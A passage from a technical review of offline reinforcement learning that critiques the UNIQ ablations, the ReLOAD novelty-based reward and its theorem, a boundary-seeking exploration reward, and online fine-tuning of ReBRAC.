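*UNIQ* reports an average of 85.2 over three seeds, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 89.7 for ReBRAC and 92.9 for EDAC. The gain over IQL is hard to attribute to the calibration. On four datasets with one seed, the full method averaged 59.4, a version with a fixed τ 49.1, and a version without calibration 45.2. But the two reduced versions used κ = 1, while the full method used κ = 0 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other three. With κ = 1, the full method scores 48.0, which is no better than the fixed τ and 3 points above the version without calibration. The ablations also don't match the main results.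 On Hopper's medium-replay data, the first seed scored 59.3 in the ablation, but the three-seed average is 101.6, so the other two seeds would have had to average 123. The ablation runs probably differed in some other way, such as their length.

### Familiar with what?

A novelty score measures distance from its training data, which the designer can choose. In *From Novelty to Imitation*, Chaudhary and Behera (2025) introduce ReLOAD, which trains an RND predictor on pairs of consecutive states, without actions, from a single expert episode. It then runs the predictor on the whole dataset and trains IQL with the novelty penalty, the negative prediction error, as the only reward. A clumsy movement that is common in the dataset therefore scores badly, whereas an ordinary RND penalty for it would be small.

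With ten seeds, ReLOAD averaged 81.5 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 76.9 for IQL with the true rewards. It also led on AntMaze, by 70.8 to 65.2. The locomotion lead is no larger than the differences between published IQL results, since *UNIQ* reports an IQL average of 81.6. A single good episode therefore seems to be about as useful as the full reward signal on these tasks. But Chaudhary and Behera chose the expert episode by its true return, so the method still requires knowing which episode was good.

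If the new reward is negative at every step, the agent has an incentive to end episodes early, for example by falling over. Chaudhary and Behera offer an optional transformation, α·exp(−β × error), to stabilize training. It also removes this incentive because it makes every reward positive.

They give a theorem stating that the average error on broad data exceeds the average error on expert data. It assumes that the error is high on some non-expert transitions, but the proof treats the error as high on average across all of them. Suppose the error is 1 on expert-like transitions, which make up half of the broad data, 2 on another 5 percent, and 0 on the remaining 45 percent. The assumptions hold, but the average error on the broad data is 0.6, below the expert average of 1. Errors near 0 on unfamiliar inputs are the same overgeneralization that Jeong and colleagues found in ordinary RND.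 They would do more harm here because the agent would seek out the transitions where the error is wrongly low.

### Seeking the edge of the data

The usual case for avoiding unfamiliar actions assumes that the agent never gets more data. If people plan to use the trained agent to collect more training data, a policy that sticks to familiar actions will gather little new information. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose aiming for moderate uncertainty instead. They train the agent in a simulator that is unreliable in some regions, then deploy it without further updates. The agent should explore along the boundary of these regions and stay out of their interior.

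Let U(s) be the uncertainty at state s and U_mid the target level. The obvious reward is highest where U(s) = U_mid, but it leads the agent to stop at one point on the edge and stay there. Roknilamouki and colleagues therefore reward movement. For a step Δs, the extra reward is

$$\tanh\!\big(U_{\text{mid}} - U(s)\big)\,\nabla U(s)\cdot\Delta s \;+\; \big(1 - |\tanh(U(s) - U_{\text{mid}})|\big)\,\big(W\nabla U(s)\big)\cdot\Delta s,$$

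where ∇U points in the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest, and W turns it by 90 degrees. Below the target level, the first term rewards steps towards higher uncertainty, and above the level it rewards steps back. Over a long path the gains and losses of this term nearly cancel, so it gives no reason to keep moving once the agent reaches the edge. The second term does, because it pays for steps along the edge.

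In experiments with SAC on a two-dimensional navigation task, using five seeds, an agent given only the new reward circled the uncertain region, while an agent with the simpler reward hovered around one spot. When the task also rewarded reaching a goal, the agent with the new reward circled first and headed for the goal near the end of the episode.

The test used an uncertainty function that Roknilamouki and colleagues wrote by hand, so it doesn't show whether the method works with learned scores. They suggest RND as one possible replacement but note that it would need calibration. RND's gradient would also be a problem, since both terms of the reward depend on the direction of ∇U, and the RND design that first failed offline had gradients too noisy for an actor to follow. In more than two dimensions, there is also no single direction along the boundary. Walker2d's 17-dimensional state allows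 rotation in 136 independent planes, and an agent with one fixed W may keep circling a small part of the boundary.

The proposal also depends on uncertainty rising before danger does. For the delivery robot, the top of the stairs is familiar but moving half a meter further is fatal, so even moderate uncertainty may be too much. Roknilamouki and colleagues require a target uncertainty below the level at which harm becomes unrecoverable, which someone has to determine in advance.

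A cautious policy can still improve later. Tarasov and colleagues continued to train ReBRAC online after its offline phase, removing the critic's penalty and gradually halving the actor's. The average score rose from 24.0 to 100.1 on four hand manipulation datasets and from 75.7 to 85.2 on AntMaze, although the score on one large AntMaze dataset fell from 47.0 to 39.5. Unlike the fixed policy of Roknilamouki and colleagues, this agent keeps learning while it acts, which carries risks on a real robot.
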